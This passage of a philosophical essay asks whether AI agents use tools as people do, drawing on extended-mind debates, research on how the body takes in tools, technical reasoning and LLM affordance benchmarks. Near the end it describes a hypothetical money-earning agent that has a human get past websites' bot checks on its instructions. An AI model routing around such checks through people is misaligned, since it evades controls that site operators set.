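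However, the harness still receives the user's instruction, runs the model at every step and delivers the final answer, as the app did. The app followed a fixed sequence of steps, whereas in an agent the model's output determines what the harness does next. That seems enough to make the harness serve the model and not the reverse, but it raises the question of what the agent is.

### Where does the agent end?

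Otto's skin roughly separates him from his notebook, but an AI agent has no such boundary. If the agent is the model alone, the harness, programs and notes are all outside it and could all be extensions. If the agent also includes its harness and files, the notes are already inside it, as memories are inside Otto, and only the robot and the world are left to extend into. Whether the agent's tools extend its cognition can therefore depend on where someone draws the boundary, even if the system works in the same way.

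The most natural boundary for the agent includes the model and the loop that keeps it running, but not the programs and notes. A model alone can't meet the condition that Digital Andy failed, because it can't produce a request for anything without software to run it repeatedly. Counting every file as part of the agent would make extension true by definition. If the programs are outside the agent, the claim that a measuring program extends it is at least a substantial one.

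In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, a later restatement of the thesis, Chalmers gives another reason to care about how an agent is connected to its tools. Clark had described a woman, Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through a silicon circuit outside her head that connects directly to her brain. Even prominent opponents of the extended mind accept that this circuit is part of her thinking. Chalmers therefore restricts the thesis to the controversial cases, in which something outside a person becomes part of their thinking through perception and action. This includes Otto's notebook, which he sees and writes in, but excludes Diva's circuit, which she neither perceives nor acts on.

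This also raises what Chalmers considers by far the strongest objection, that the mind may be whatever happens between perception and action, so anything a person has to look at or handle would be outside it. Chalmers doesn't consider this decisive and thinks the best reply is that an outside state can explain behavior in much the same way as an ordinary belief, even if the person reaches it by looking.

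The objection is hard even to state for a language model, because measurements and the model's own written reasoning both reach it as tokens. If the mind's boundary is at the input, so that receiving a measurement counts as perception and the program is outside the mind, then the model's written reasoning is outside too. That seems wrong if the model has a mind at all. A defender of the boundary would have to find some other difference between the two kinds of text, such as where they came from.

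The mind may have no single boundary. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes a criterion based on Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that statistically separate a system from its surroundings. Once you know the state of the blanket, the outside gives you no further information about the inside. The paper concludes that the mind has nested boundaries, some of which include objects in the environment. An agent might then have one boundary around the model and another around the model with its tools, and asking which is the real one would be a mistake.

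### The pencil that thought

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is part of a process because it interacts closely with that process. The nerves that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. They argue that Otto's dependence on his notebook, however close, can't by itself make the notebook part of his memory.

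In a reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark says that nobody believes a pencil thinks. He compares it to a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, which doesn't see a spiral but is part of a monkey that does. The question is what makes something part of a larger thinking system, and the conditions on Otto's notebook were meant to answer it. Chalmers adds that the argument never inferred that an object is part of a mind just from its being coupled to one, because it also depended on the parity principle.

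These replies seem right about the fallacy, but they don't meet Adams and Aizawa's other demand, for an account of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that it must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on social convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, but nobody had to agree on what a thought about a dog means. The words in Otto's notebook have only conventional meaning, so on this proposal no thinking takes place in the notebook.

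Clark accepts, at least for argument's sake, that a thinking system needs some non-derived content, but denies that every part needs it. He imagines Martians who can store exact images of pages and read them later. We would surely count the images as part of their memory, although they contain only writing, whose meaning comes from convention. When Otto reads his notebook, the whole process includes his brain, which supplies whatever non-derived content is required.

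That reply helps an AI agent only if its model supplies some non-derived content. The coordinates that a measuring program prints are conventional symbols. If everything in the model is conventional too, neither the model nor the program thinks by Adams and Aizawa's standard, so the program has no thinking to extend. Whether a model's symbols have meaning of their own is a question about grounding, so looking at tool use can't settle this objection.

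Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains and tools process information in very different ways. A brain is at least a candidate for a natural kind, while people can make tools out of anything and on any principle, so a science of brains-with-tools would have no single subject. This argument is weaker against AI. A language model is itself an artifact, so its tools can't be excluded from its cognition just for being artifacts. Still, a neural network with billions of parameters works very differently from a short measuring script.

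### The mutual manipulability test

We can ask how scientists decide what belongs to a mechanism instead of relying on intuitions about pencils. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, which David Kaplan applied to extended cognition in 2012. Under this test, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part.

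Suppose someone is doing long multiplication on paper. Changing a figure on the page changes the answer, and giving the person a different problem changes the figures they write, so the figures and the calculation affect each other. Stopping the person's heart would also end the multiplication, but switching to another problem of similar difficulty would leave it beating much as before. The heart is therefore a background condition for arithmetic, not part of the mechanism that does it.

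The agent's measuring program would probably pass. If you added two centimeters to every coordinate it printed, the gripper would go to the wrong place unless the agent noticed. If you asked the agent to open a drawer instead, it would measure something else. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on the agents in OpenRUA, but it would be much easier than the same experiment with people, because a researcher could save the text at a given moment, change one number and run the same model again from there.

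Passing the test would be evidence that the program is more than a background condition, but it wouldn't settle the argument. Two people in conversation also change each other's behavior, and we don't usually conclude that they share a mind. Craver's full account also requires the component to be part of the system already, and opponents of the extended mind deny that notebooks and programs are.

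### Are tools parts of the mind or only aids?

Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), grants that cognition is embedded, meaning that it depends heavily on the environment, in ways psychologists had not expected. For example, if you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in a room, you can look for the only thing that moves instead of keeping a detailed picture of the room in your head. The room makes the problem easier, but it doesn't follow that the room is part of your mind.

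Rupert argues that we should prefer the embedded view unless the extended view explains more, because the embedded view covers the same facts with less disruption to existing theories. He also warns against inferring that something is part of a process because we need to study it to understand that process. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, you need to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, a psychologist may need to study Otto's notebook to understand him, even if the notebook is not part of his mind.

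The robot agent that dropped a hammer after measuring its handle correctly seems to support Rupert. To explain the failure, we have to distinguish the instrument, which worked, from the user, which misused the measurement. A defender of extension can answer that we draw the same kind of distinction between parts of a single brain. Someone can see a cup clearly and still knock it over, but that doesn't mean vision is outside the mind. A division of labor is therefore compatible with either view, and in this case people holding either one would make the same predictions.

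Rupert also objects that the view would count too much as mind, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. Otto can easily look up a number in the telephone directory and would trust what he found, so the view seems to imply that he already believes every number in it. Clark and Chalmers could reply that he doesn't, because he has never consciously accepted them. But then what counts as belief depends on conscious acceptance, which happens inside the head, and it becomes more natural to say that the mind uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of the mind.

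Chalmers thinks that requirements about acceptance can limit the bloat, and he accepts whatever remains as a surprising but correct result. The problem is larger for an AI agent with web access, which can reach far more than a telephone directory. Requiring that the agent has already accepted the information would exclude the web and keep the agent's own notes. But it would also exclude most of what the model learned in training, because training adjusts the parameters without the model first accepting anything. A condition that excludes the model's own memory but keeps its notes can't be right for language models. Relying on trust and regular use instead would avoid this problem but let more of the web back in.

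### What remains when the tool is removed

Whether or not a tool is part of the mind, one can ask what its user is able to do without it. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, a mathematical model published in July, calls a tool complementary if its user keeps the skill after losing the tool, and competitive if using it makes the user more dependent. A map is complementary, because people who use one learn their way around. Satellite navigation is competitive. (Sutton's complementarity is a different idea, about how a tool and a brain divide the work while both are present.)

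Krakauer follows two quantities that change together. Competence, written c here, is how well the user performs without the tool. Reliance, x, is the share of the work that the user passes to it. Both run from 0 to 1. Competence changes at the rate:

dc/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − c) − μxc

The first term is learning, which grows with the share of the work that users do themselves, 1 − x, and stops when competence reaches a ceiling, τ. The second term is the skill users lose by passing work to the tool. The constants r and μ set the speeds of learning and loss, respectively. The ceiling τ is the tool's transparency, meaning how much of its working a user could reconstruct mentally. It is close to 1 for a map or an abacus and low for satellite navigation, which gives instructions without showing how it found the route.

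A separate equation describes reliance, which rises when the tool is easily available and competence has dropped below a threshold, and falls when the tool is often unavailable. The two equations therefore form a feedback loop in which people who lose some skill rely on the tool more, and so lose more skill.

As a result, two people with the same tool can end up with very different levels of competence. With fully transparent tools and an availability of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, competence settles at either 0.99 or 0.19, depending on where the person started. If availability rises above about 0.87, the skilled state disappears and competence collapses. The skill then returns only after availability falls below about 0.38. Krakauer concludes that children should learn arithmetic before they get calculators, and programming before they get coding agents.

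The specific thresholds come from parameter values Krakauer chose and are not measurements of real people. Some parts of the model have good support. A meta-analysis of 53 studies found that unused skills fade, and Krakauer's fit to it gives a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 for physical ones. The evidence for two stable states is much weaker, and no study has yet measured competence, reliance and availability together.

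Krakauer applies the model to people who use tools, including AI. Applying it to an AI agent that uses tools reveals a difference from human tool use that the extended mind debate tends to miss. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works. In the equation, r and μ are then both zero, so the agent's competence doesn't change, however much it relies on its program, and its tools are neither complementary nor competitive. An expert with an abacus can learn to calculate on an imagined one, but an agent that has measured a thousand nuts is neither better nor worse at locating the next one unaided.

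Lack of transparency doesn't explain this. An agent that writes its own measuring program can see all the code, and during the same job it could in principle follow the steps without running the program. But once that text is gone, the agent loses whatever it gained from it. Notes can carry the method to another job, but they too are an outside resource that someone could take away. Only further training changes what the model can do alone. A fair comparison with people would test a model without tools before and after training it with tools.

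By Clark and Chalmers's standards, this difference doesn't count against extension. They take a drop in performance when a tool is removed as a sign that it was part of the system, just as performance drops when someone loses part of the brain. Otto is a good case of an extended mind because he can't manage without his notebook, whereas a map reader who has learned the route has less need of the map. So an agent could extend its cognition as Otto does even if its tools don't change it the way tools commonly change people.

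In Krakauer's model, the user and the tool can also change places, because the agent is whichever party sets the goal and chooses how to pursue it. If the human is uncertain about the goal, and the tool is at least as good at remembering and carrying out steps and better at choosing them, the tool becomes the agent and the human becomes its instrument. The robot experiments in OpenRUA fall between these two arrangements, because the researchers set the goals and the language model chose how to reach them.

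## The view that human tool use depends on having a body

The argument for extended cognition concerns what a tool does for its user, so it can apply to users without bodies. Another philosophical tradition starts with the experience of using a tool well and treats the body as central.

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger describes how someone hammering attends to the job and hardly notices the hammer while the work goes smoothly. The hammer becomes a thing to look at and think about only if it breaks, goes missing or proves too heavy. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Maurice Merleau-Ponty writes about a blind man with a cane. Once the man is used to the cane, he feels the curb at its tip, without having to work out from the pressure on his palm what the cane is touching. He perceives with the cane and no longer perceives it as an object. Sighted people can have the same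 experience. Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026), in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, quote William James, who wrote in 1890 that a surgeon seems to perceive the end of the knife directly.

The agent that fitted a nut onto a peg calculated where the nut was, much as someone new to a cane might work out the position of a curb. A practiced cane user no longer has to do this. On the body view, more practice would not have freed the agent from calculating. A cane can become part of the blind man's body because he already moves and feels that body from the inside, without calculating where his hand is. A language model has no such body, so its tools can only be objects that give it readings.

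Nobody knows how to test whether a model has the cane user's experience. But the view also claims that a practiced user's brain comes to treat the tool as part of the body, and experiments can test that. Psychologists call this change incorporation. The idea goes back to 1911, when the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that the brain keeps a constantly updated record of the body's posture, called the body schema, and that this record can come to include objects we move.

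### Rakes and grabbers

In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura looked for incorporation in single brain cells. Japanese macaques rarely use tools in the wild, but after about two weeks of training they can skillfully pull in food with a rake (Maravita and Iriki, *Tools for the body (schema)*, 2004). The researchers recorded from cells that respond both when something touches the monkey's hand and when the monkey sees something near the hand. Such a cell's visual receptive field is the region of space in which seeing something makes the cell respond.

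Before the monkey used the rake, this field surrounded the hand and moved with it. After five minutes of raking, the field of some cells covered the whole length of the rake. Other cells responded to touch around the shoulder and neck, and their visual fields grew from the space within arm's reach to the space within reach of the rake.

The fields grew only when the monkey used the rake, not when it merely held it, and they shrank back when it retrieved food by hand again, according to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*. Cells that responded to touch on the fingers showed no expansion, which makes sense because a rake lengthens the reach but doesn't improve the grip.

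In a later experiment, the monkeys raked while watching their hands on a video monitor. The visual fields formed around the image of the hand and then stretched along the image of the rake. When the researchers removed everything from the picture but a spot at the rake's tip, like a computer cursor, a field formed around the spot. The monkeys also pulled back their real hands when a picture of a snake or spider approached the hand on the screen. So a thing doesn't have to look solid or touch the body for the brain to incorporate it, and it may only have to move when the user moves.

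In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009) looked for signs of incorporation in how people move. Volunteers reached for and picked up a block with a bare hand, then with a 40 cm mechanical grabber, then with the bare hand again. If using the grabber made the brain represent a longer arm, the bare arm should move differently afterward. In the first 14 volunteers, the hand took longer to reach its top speed, the top speed was lower and the whole movement lasted longer. The way the fingers closed on the block did not change. A repetition with 18 people gave almost the same results. Pointing changed too, although nobody had practiced pointing with the grabber. Another 17 people who trained with a 300 g wrist weight, as heavy as the grabber, showed no change, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

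In the fourth experiment, 12 blindfolded volunteers felt touches on the right arm and pointed to them with the left hand. After using the grabber, they placed the elbow and the middle fingertip farther apart than before, as if the arm had grown.

In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the neuroscientist Michael Arbib questioned this interpretation. He suggested that people move more slowly after putting down a tool because they are less confident, and that the blindfolded volunteers might have been pointing within a changed space rather than at a changed body. Cardinali replied that the volunteers had handled the grabber well from the start, and Maravita noted that only the measures linked to arm length had changed. These replies answer the first objection better than the second.

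Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. Maravita and Iriki describe a patient, P.P., who neglected one side of the space close to her body. When she tried to mark the middle of a nearby line, she put the mark too far to the right. On lines beyond her reach, she didn't make this error with a laser pointer, but she did with a long stick. The stick apparently made her brain treat distant space as if it were near.

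### Feeling along a rod

In *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body*, Miller, Montroni and colleagues (2018) studied a tool closer to the blind man's cane than to rakes and grabbers, which are for reaching. Volunteers held a wooden rod that they couldn't see and indicated where along its length something had hit it. The study included six experiments, most with 10 participants. People located hits anywhere on the rod as accurately as touches on their own arm, according to *Tools*, a summary by Inserm, the French research institute that took part in the study.

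A rod has no nerves, so the information has to come through the hand. When something hits a rod, the rod vibrates in several patterns at once, each with its own frequency. In every pattern, some points of the rod swing widely and others stay still. A hit sets off a pattern strongly if it lands where that pattern swings widely, and not at all if it lands on a still point. In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

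initial size of pattern n ∝ wₙ(l) / ωₙ

Here l is the point of impact, wₙ(l) is how far pattern n swings at that point, and ωₙ is the pattern's frequency. Each point of impact therefore produces a different mixture of vibrations, and the nervous system has to infer the point from the mixture. In one experiment, the volunteers didn't know that the far half of the rod was only foam. The foam vibrated in a way they didn't expect, and they couldn't locate hits on that half.

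The volunteers were more accurate when they moved the rod against the object themselves than when someone else struck it. As they brought the rod into contact, they loosened their grip, which made the vibrations last longer. Sensing with the rod therefore depended partly on how well they moved, as the body view would predict.

But the experiments also show a similarity between the cane user and the agent. The cane user doesn't consciously work anything out, yet the nervous system infers a location from a signal, as the agent's program did, so calculation alone can't be the difference between them.

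The human brain seems to do this calculation with mechanisms it already uses for the body. Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body* describes a 2019 follow-up in which 16 people judged whether two touches on a one-meter rod had landed in the same place. They were right 96% of the time, without practice or feedback. When both touches landed in the same place, the brain's response to the second was weaker. This weakening appeared within 52 milliseconds in the brain area for touch, and about as quickly when the touches were on the arm. The rod vibrates for about 100 milliseconds, so the brain locates the touch before the vibration stops. One patient who could feel touch but had lost the sense of where her right arm was could also locate the touches.

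Alessandro Farnè, the senior author of both studies, says that no participant thought the rod had become part of their body. The studies therefore show that the brain reuses its mechanisms for the body when people use a tool, but not that people feel the tool is part of them.

Miller, Fabio and colleagues (2023), in *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools*, proposed a specific calculation that arms and rods share. A surveyor can fix a position by estimating its distance from known landmarks. On the forearm, the landmarks are the wrist and elbow, and on a rod they are the handle and tip. The longer a distance is, the less certain the estimate. The brain combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the more certain one. If v₁ and v₂ are their variances, meaning the squares of their typical errors, then:

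combined variance = (v₁ × v₂) / (v₁ + v₂)

Suppose that the typical error is a fifth of the distance and that the rod is one meter long. A tap 10 cm from the handle gives errors of 2 cm and 18 cm, which combine to about 2.0 cm. A tap in the middle gives two errors of 10 cm, which combine to about 7.1 cm. People should therefore be most precise near the ends of the rod and least precise in the middle. Miller and colleagues found this pattern, which matches earlier results for the arm.

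In May 2026, Longo and colleagues reported another trait that the hand and a held object share. Twenty people held a square wooden board while a researcher tapped one of 36 points on it. People locate touches on the hand more precisely across its width than along its length, and the same was true of the board. In a second experiment, volunteers turned the forearm by 90 degrees, and the pattern turned with the hand. But people are very poor at locating taps on a tabletop under a resting hand, so contact with an object isn't enough, and it seems that a person has to hold it.

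### Is it only attention?

Some of these effects may have little to do with the body schema. In a task used in many experiments on people, a volunteer feels a buzz on the thumb or finger and reports which one, while trying to ignore a flashing light. A light near the hand interferes more than a distant one. After someone has used a tool, a light at its far end also interferes more, as if the space around the hand now reached that far.

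However, people also tend to pay attention to where their tool is working. Those holding one tool on the right respond more to lights on the right, but this difference disappears when they hold a tool in each hand. A shift of attention explains this more easily than the idea that people treat the tool as a longer arm.

Holmes (2012), in *Does tool use extend peripersonal space?*, re-analyzed seven experiments with this task and broadly confirmed that tool use does not literally extend the space around the hand. But the effects were small, the experiments had little statistical power, and Holmes doubts that the task can answer the question at all. According to *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* (2023), tool use might instead add the tool's working end to the space around the hand, or move that space from the hand to the working end.

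Attention could explain why a light at a tool's tip interferes with touch, and perhaps some of the change in the macaques' cells. It doesn't explain how someone can tell that a hit landed a third of the way along a rod, or why errors in locating hits follow the same pattern on a rod as on an arm. So the evidence for incorporation is stronger for sensing with a tool than for tools stretching the space around the body.

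### Technical reasoning

Incorporation might explain how someone controls a hammer and feels through it, but not how they know that a hammer will drive a nail and a sponge won't. The psychologist François Osiurak attributes this knowledge to technical reasoning, or reasoning about the physical properties of objects and what the objects can do to each other.

In *Shaping the physical world to our ends*, Osiurak, Federico and colleagues (2025) describe how technical reasoning works. Suppose a ball has rolled under a couch. You know from experience that a long, rigid object can transmit a push. You check what is within reach, perhaps a scarf and a broom, and imagine the broom pushing the ball out. You choose a grip and a movement only after that. *Pantomime of tool use* attributes the imagined action to technical reasoning and the hand's movement to a separate motor system that has no access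 to the goal.

The main evidence comes from people with damage to the left side of the brain. Osiurak and Massen (2014), in *The cognitive and neural bases of human tool use*, mention patients who light a candle correctly and then try to smoke it. *How Our Cognition Shapes and Is Shaped by Technology* describes others who rub a nail with a hammer instead of hitting it. An older explanation was that such patients have lost a store of movements, one for each familiar tool. But patients who struggle with familiar tools also tend to struggle when they have to get an object out of a box with an unfamiliar tool or by bending a wire into a hook. Osiurak's group argues in *Effects of dividing attention on memory*, a commentary on other researchers' work, that a missing store of movements can't explain this, because nobody has a stored movement for a new tool. Damage to an area called PF, in the left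 parietal lobe, impairs the use of both familiar and new tools.

Osiurak and colleagues then used brain scans to test whether this area handles physical reasoning in general. In the first experiment, 34 people worked out how to move a red cube through a glass box and chose between two tools. In the second, 35 people solved physical problems without tools, such as pouring water, completed abstract pattern puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and chose the right endings for cartoon stories. Left PF was active in the tool task, the physical problems and the cartoons, all of which involved physical events, but not in the pattern puzzles. Brain activity alone can't show that an area is necessary for a task, but together with the evidence from patients it makes a good case for a distinct ability to reason about physical events.

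Technical reasoning and incorporation are compatible. In *Four ways of (mis-)conceiving embodiment in tool use*, Osiurak and Federico (2020) accept that people incorporate tools and that most knowledge of how objects behave comes from handling them. They deny only that this knowledge consists of replaying the movements and sensations through which a person acquired it.

Other psychologists think Osiurak gives reasoning too large a role. *Response*, a reply to the commentary, argues that reasoning works well when it is easy to see how a tool works but may not be enough for complex tools. It cites patients with severe loss of general knowledge who also became worse at using tools. An intermediate theory combines reasoning about a tool's properties with stored knowledge of how to handle it, as Hao, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Tool Selection through Low-dimensional Attribute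 Alignment of Vision and Language*.

### People born without hands

Many people born without hands use tools skillfully with their feet, for example to eat or write. Human tool use therefore doesn't depend on having hands. It might still depend on having a body, because the body could incorporate a pen held in a foot as it does one held in a hand.

In most people, part of the visual cortex responds to pictures of both hands and tools. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, in *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex* (2017), found the same overlap in four of five people born without hands. This suggests that the overlap can develop without years of holding tools by hand.

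This counts against the idea that the brain's organization for tools comes from using them by hand. It only modestly supports technical reasoning, because these people had plenty of experience using tools with their feet, and seeing a tool is not the same as using one. No person has ever learned about tools without a body, as a language model does.

### What sets human tool use apart

If incorporation were the key to human tool use, one would expect other primates to lack it. Krist Vaesen's *The Cognitive Bases of Human Tool Use* (2012) compares humans with other primates in nine capacities:

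- hand-eye coordination
- flexibility of the body schema
- causal reasoning
- knowledge of what objects are for
- executive control, such as planning and resisting impulses
- social learning
- teaching
- social intelligence
- language

Vaesen finds striking differences in eight of them. The exception is the flexible body schema, which the macaques with rakes also have. Incorporating a tool into the body schema may be necessary for human tool use, but it can't be what makes human tool use special.

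A language model has almost the opposite profile to a macaque. It has no body schema, but it has language, extensive knowledge of what objects are for, and access to much of what people have taught each other in writing. Causal reasoning is the most important factor in the technical reasoning account, and researchers have tested language models on it.

### Can language models find a substitute tool?

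The tests concern affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for someone. For example, you can dry your feet with a shirt but not with a pair of glasses. In 2000, the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson found that people distinguished sentences describing possible uses from sentences describing impossible ones, while a statistical language model of the time did not. Jones and colleagues repeated the test in 2022. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, distinguished the two kinds of sentence, though less reliably than people did. Two other models did not.

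Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), who describe these studies in *Reasoning about Affordances*, built on a harder test by Yiu and colleagues from 2023. One problem is to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The right choice is the teapot, though the ruler is more closely associated with compasses. Adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. Gjerde and colleagues point out that the gap between adults and children was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4, and nobody concludes from the larger gap that children can't innovate.

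For their own test, Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems with four options each. Two options were things people associate with the missing tool, one was irrelevant, and one was unrelated to the tool but suitable. For example, the options for taking a hot cake out of the oven without mittens were a saucepan lid, a chef's hat, a balloon and the correct answer, a beach towel.

In the first experiment, 100 people in Britain averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored about 12 to 14 percentage points lower when it had to name an object immediately, but 85% when told to assess each object before choosing. GPT-3.5 scored far lower.

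The second experiment had 296 human participants and four models. Some participants chose from nine objects instead of four, and others saw pictures of the objects.

| Average score | Four objects in words | Nine objects in words | Four objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object first | 86.0% | not tested | 83.0% |
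| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each object first | 81.0% | not tested | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, assessing each object first | 52.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, assessing each object first | 55.0% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time with four objects and about 11% of the time with nine. When four objects were presented in words, GPT-4o's performance was statistically indistinguishable from people's only if it assessed each object first. When they were presented as pictures, this was true whether or not it assessed each one first. With nine objects, people still did better than GPT-4o.

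The models' written answers suggest what had improved. One problem was to carry water without a glass, and the right choice was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5's answer rejected the cap because it keeps water out and doesn't hold it in. That answer recognized that the cap is waterproof but didn't apply this to the new use. GPT-4o's answer was to turn the cap over to make a container. This difference resembles Osiurak's distinction between knowing what an object is normally for and reasoning about what it can do.

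One problem, which asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, may show the limits of learning without a body. The right choice was a ruler. People were right 80% of the time, but both GPT models did very poorly, usually rejecting the ruler as not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn that a thin, hard edge can cut soft food without handling such objects. That is plausible, but the evidence is one problem out of 20, and a model could learn the same fact from a sentence in a cookbook.

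Knowledge about hands seems to matter in choosing tools, even for a system without hands. Hao and colleagues had 30 people rate 115 tools on 13 properties, such as hardness, length and how easily a hand can grasp them. They then trained models to estimate a tool's properties from a picture and the properties a task required. The resulting system chose the right tool from ten pictures 74% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o's 73%. Length, ease of grasping and involvement of the hand were the most important properties. Although the system could use this knowledge without hands, the knowledge came from ratings by people who have them.

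The models that Gjerde and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so their scores are a lower bound on what such systems can do. The test's greater weakness is that it has models choose an object in words rather than use it. The robot agent in OpenRUA is better evidence about tool use, because to write its program for opening a drawer, it had to anticipate how the gripper and handle would affect each other.

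### Kind or degree?

If the body account is right, a person with a cane and an agent with a measuring program use their tools through very different mechanisms. The person's grip, movement and sense of touch work together within a fraction of a second. The agent in OpenRUA wrote programs that used feedback, but the model was outside the feedback loop and received only the programs' output afterwards.

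Part of what incorporation achieves doesn't require a living body. Engineers can enter a tool's length into a robot's control software, which then steers the tip of the tool instead of the gripper. This serves much the same function as the longer arm that Cardinali and colleagues' volunteers seemed to gain from using a tool, although the robot's adjustment comes from the length the engineers entered rather than from use.

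The body account also explains little about many instruments people use. People read the scale on a wall thermometer and decide whether to take a coat, without feeling the air through the thermometer. An agent's measuring program also gives readings, so even if the agent differs deeply from a cane user, it does not necessarily differ in the same way from someone reading a thermometer.

If technical reasoning is the core of human tool use, agents are closer to people. In a robot agent, the model works out what one object should do to another, and other software moves the joints. This resembles the division of labor that Osiurak and colleagues propose. Agents still make mistakes in the reasoning. The one that dropped the hammer, for example, had a correct measurement but chose the wrong mechanical action. People make mechanical mistakes too, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o suggests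 that the gap between agents and people can shrink, as one would expect of a difference in degree.

However, a high score doesn't prove that a model reasons as people do. People's technical reasoning works largely without words and draws on years of handling objects. A language model might reach the same answers from descriptions, by a different process that is more like the one people use for abstract puzzles. The important question would then be whether that process fails in situations that people manage easily.

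The reasoning account is more relevant to the programs that AI agents write to measure things, because people can also use a measurement well without feeling anything through the instrument. The body account matters more for tools like the cane, where the user's own movements help produce the signal.

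## The view that a tool needs a user with needs of its own

Incorporation and technical reasoning both describe how a user handles a tool. Enactivists think an AI agent is not a user at all. They hold that minds grow out of the way living things keep themselves alive. A tool serves a purpose, and only someone for whom things can go well or badly can have a purpose. On this view, nothing can go well or badly for a language model, and better cameras or measuring programs wouldn't change that.

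The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo contributed most to this approach. One of their standard examples is a bacterium.

### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

A bacterium takes in sugar and uses it to build its own parts, including the molecules that process the sugar and the membrane that holds everything together. These parts wear out, so the bacterium must keep replacing them. Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana named this self-maintenance autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) say that the activities of a living thing constantly regenerate the organization that makes those activities possible.

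Sugar is food only in relation to something that can live on it. Thompson (2011) uses this relation to explain why a bacterium swims toward sucrose. Sucrose is food for the bacterium, so more of it is better. A poison that damages the membrane is bad in the same sense. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way the bacterium's need to stay alive makes things around it good, bad or irrelevant, without anyone assigning those values.

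Thompson adds that self-production alone isn't enough, because a cell could keep rebuilding itself and do nothing as its surroundings became harmful. The cell also needs what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to register whether conditions are getting better or worse for it and to respond. The bacterium does this by swimming to where there is more sugar.

Autonomy is a broader idea than autopoiesis. Wheeler, discussing Thompson's book *Mind in Life*, quotes Varela's 1979 definition, in which the processes in an autonomous system depend on one another to keep going as a network, make the system a unit, and determine how it can interact with its surroundings.

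### From the bacterium to the tool

Enactivists usually write about agency in general. Applied to tools, their argument has four premises:

1. To use a tool is to use it for a purpose of one's own.
2. Only a being to which things matter has purposes of its own.
3. Things matter only to a being that maintains itself.
4. AI agents do not maintain themselves.

If all four are true, no AI agent uses tools, however good its instruments are.

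Requiring a tool user to have a purpose of its own looks too strong, since a carpenter who builds a kitchen for a customer is certainly using a saw. An enactivist can answer that the carpenter has their own reasons for adopting the customer's goal, such as pay or pride in the work. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) accept in *Transforming Agency* that an autonomous being can make outside norms its own. On this view, an AI agent would use tools only if the task in its prompt mattered to it for some reason, as the kitchen matters to the carpenter.

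The premise is also stricter than biologists' definitions of tool use, which require a goal but don't explain what having one involves. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an operation, which an outsider can interpret as serving some end, from an action, whose purpose comes from whoever performs it. They use "task" for anything that can be done either way. Finding a nut on a table is a task in this sense. By their account, a person who finds the nut performs an action, while the robot agent in OpenRUA only carried out an operation.

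### Is having a goal enough?

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a system without a body can have motivation. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that none of the four requires a body, and that all except prediction require grounding.

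For Ma and Narayanan, motivation requires knowing the current state of things and a desired future state, so an agent needs a way to rank states as better or worse. Predicting text doesn't provide that ranking. It has to come from outside the symbols, and human feedback can supply it: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Ma and Narayanan consider survival just one difficult, long-running goal. They think a digital agent with an equally demanding goal, in an equally demanding digital environment, could be as intelligent as a living thing.

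They imagine an agent on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes and small programs it wrote, and put more effort into whatever paid best. It could also write its own tools. A cooperative human would transfer money and get past websites' checks for bots, but only on the agent's instructions. None of this requires the agent to have a body.

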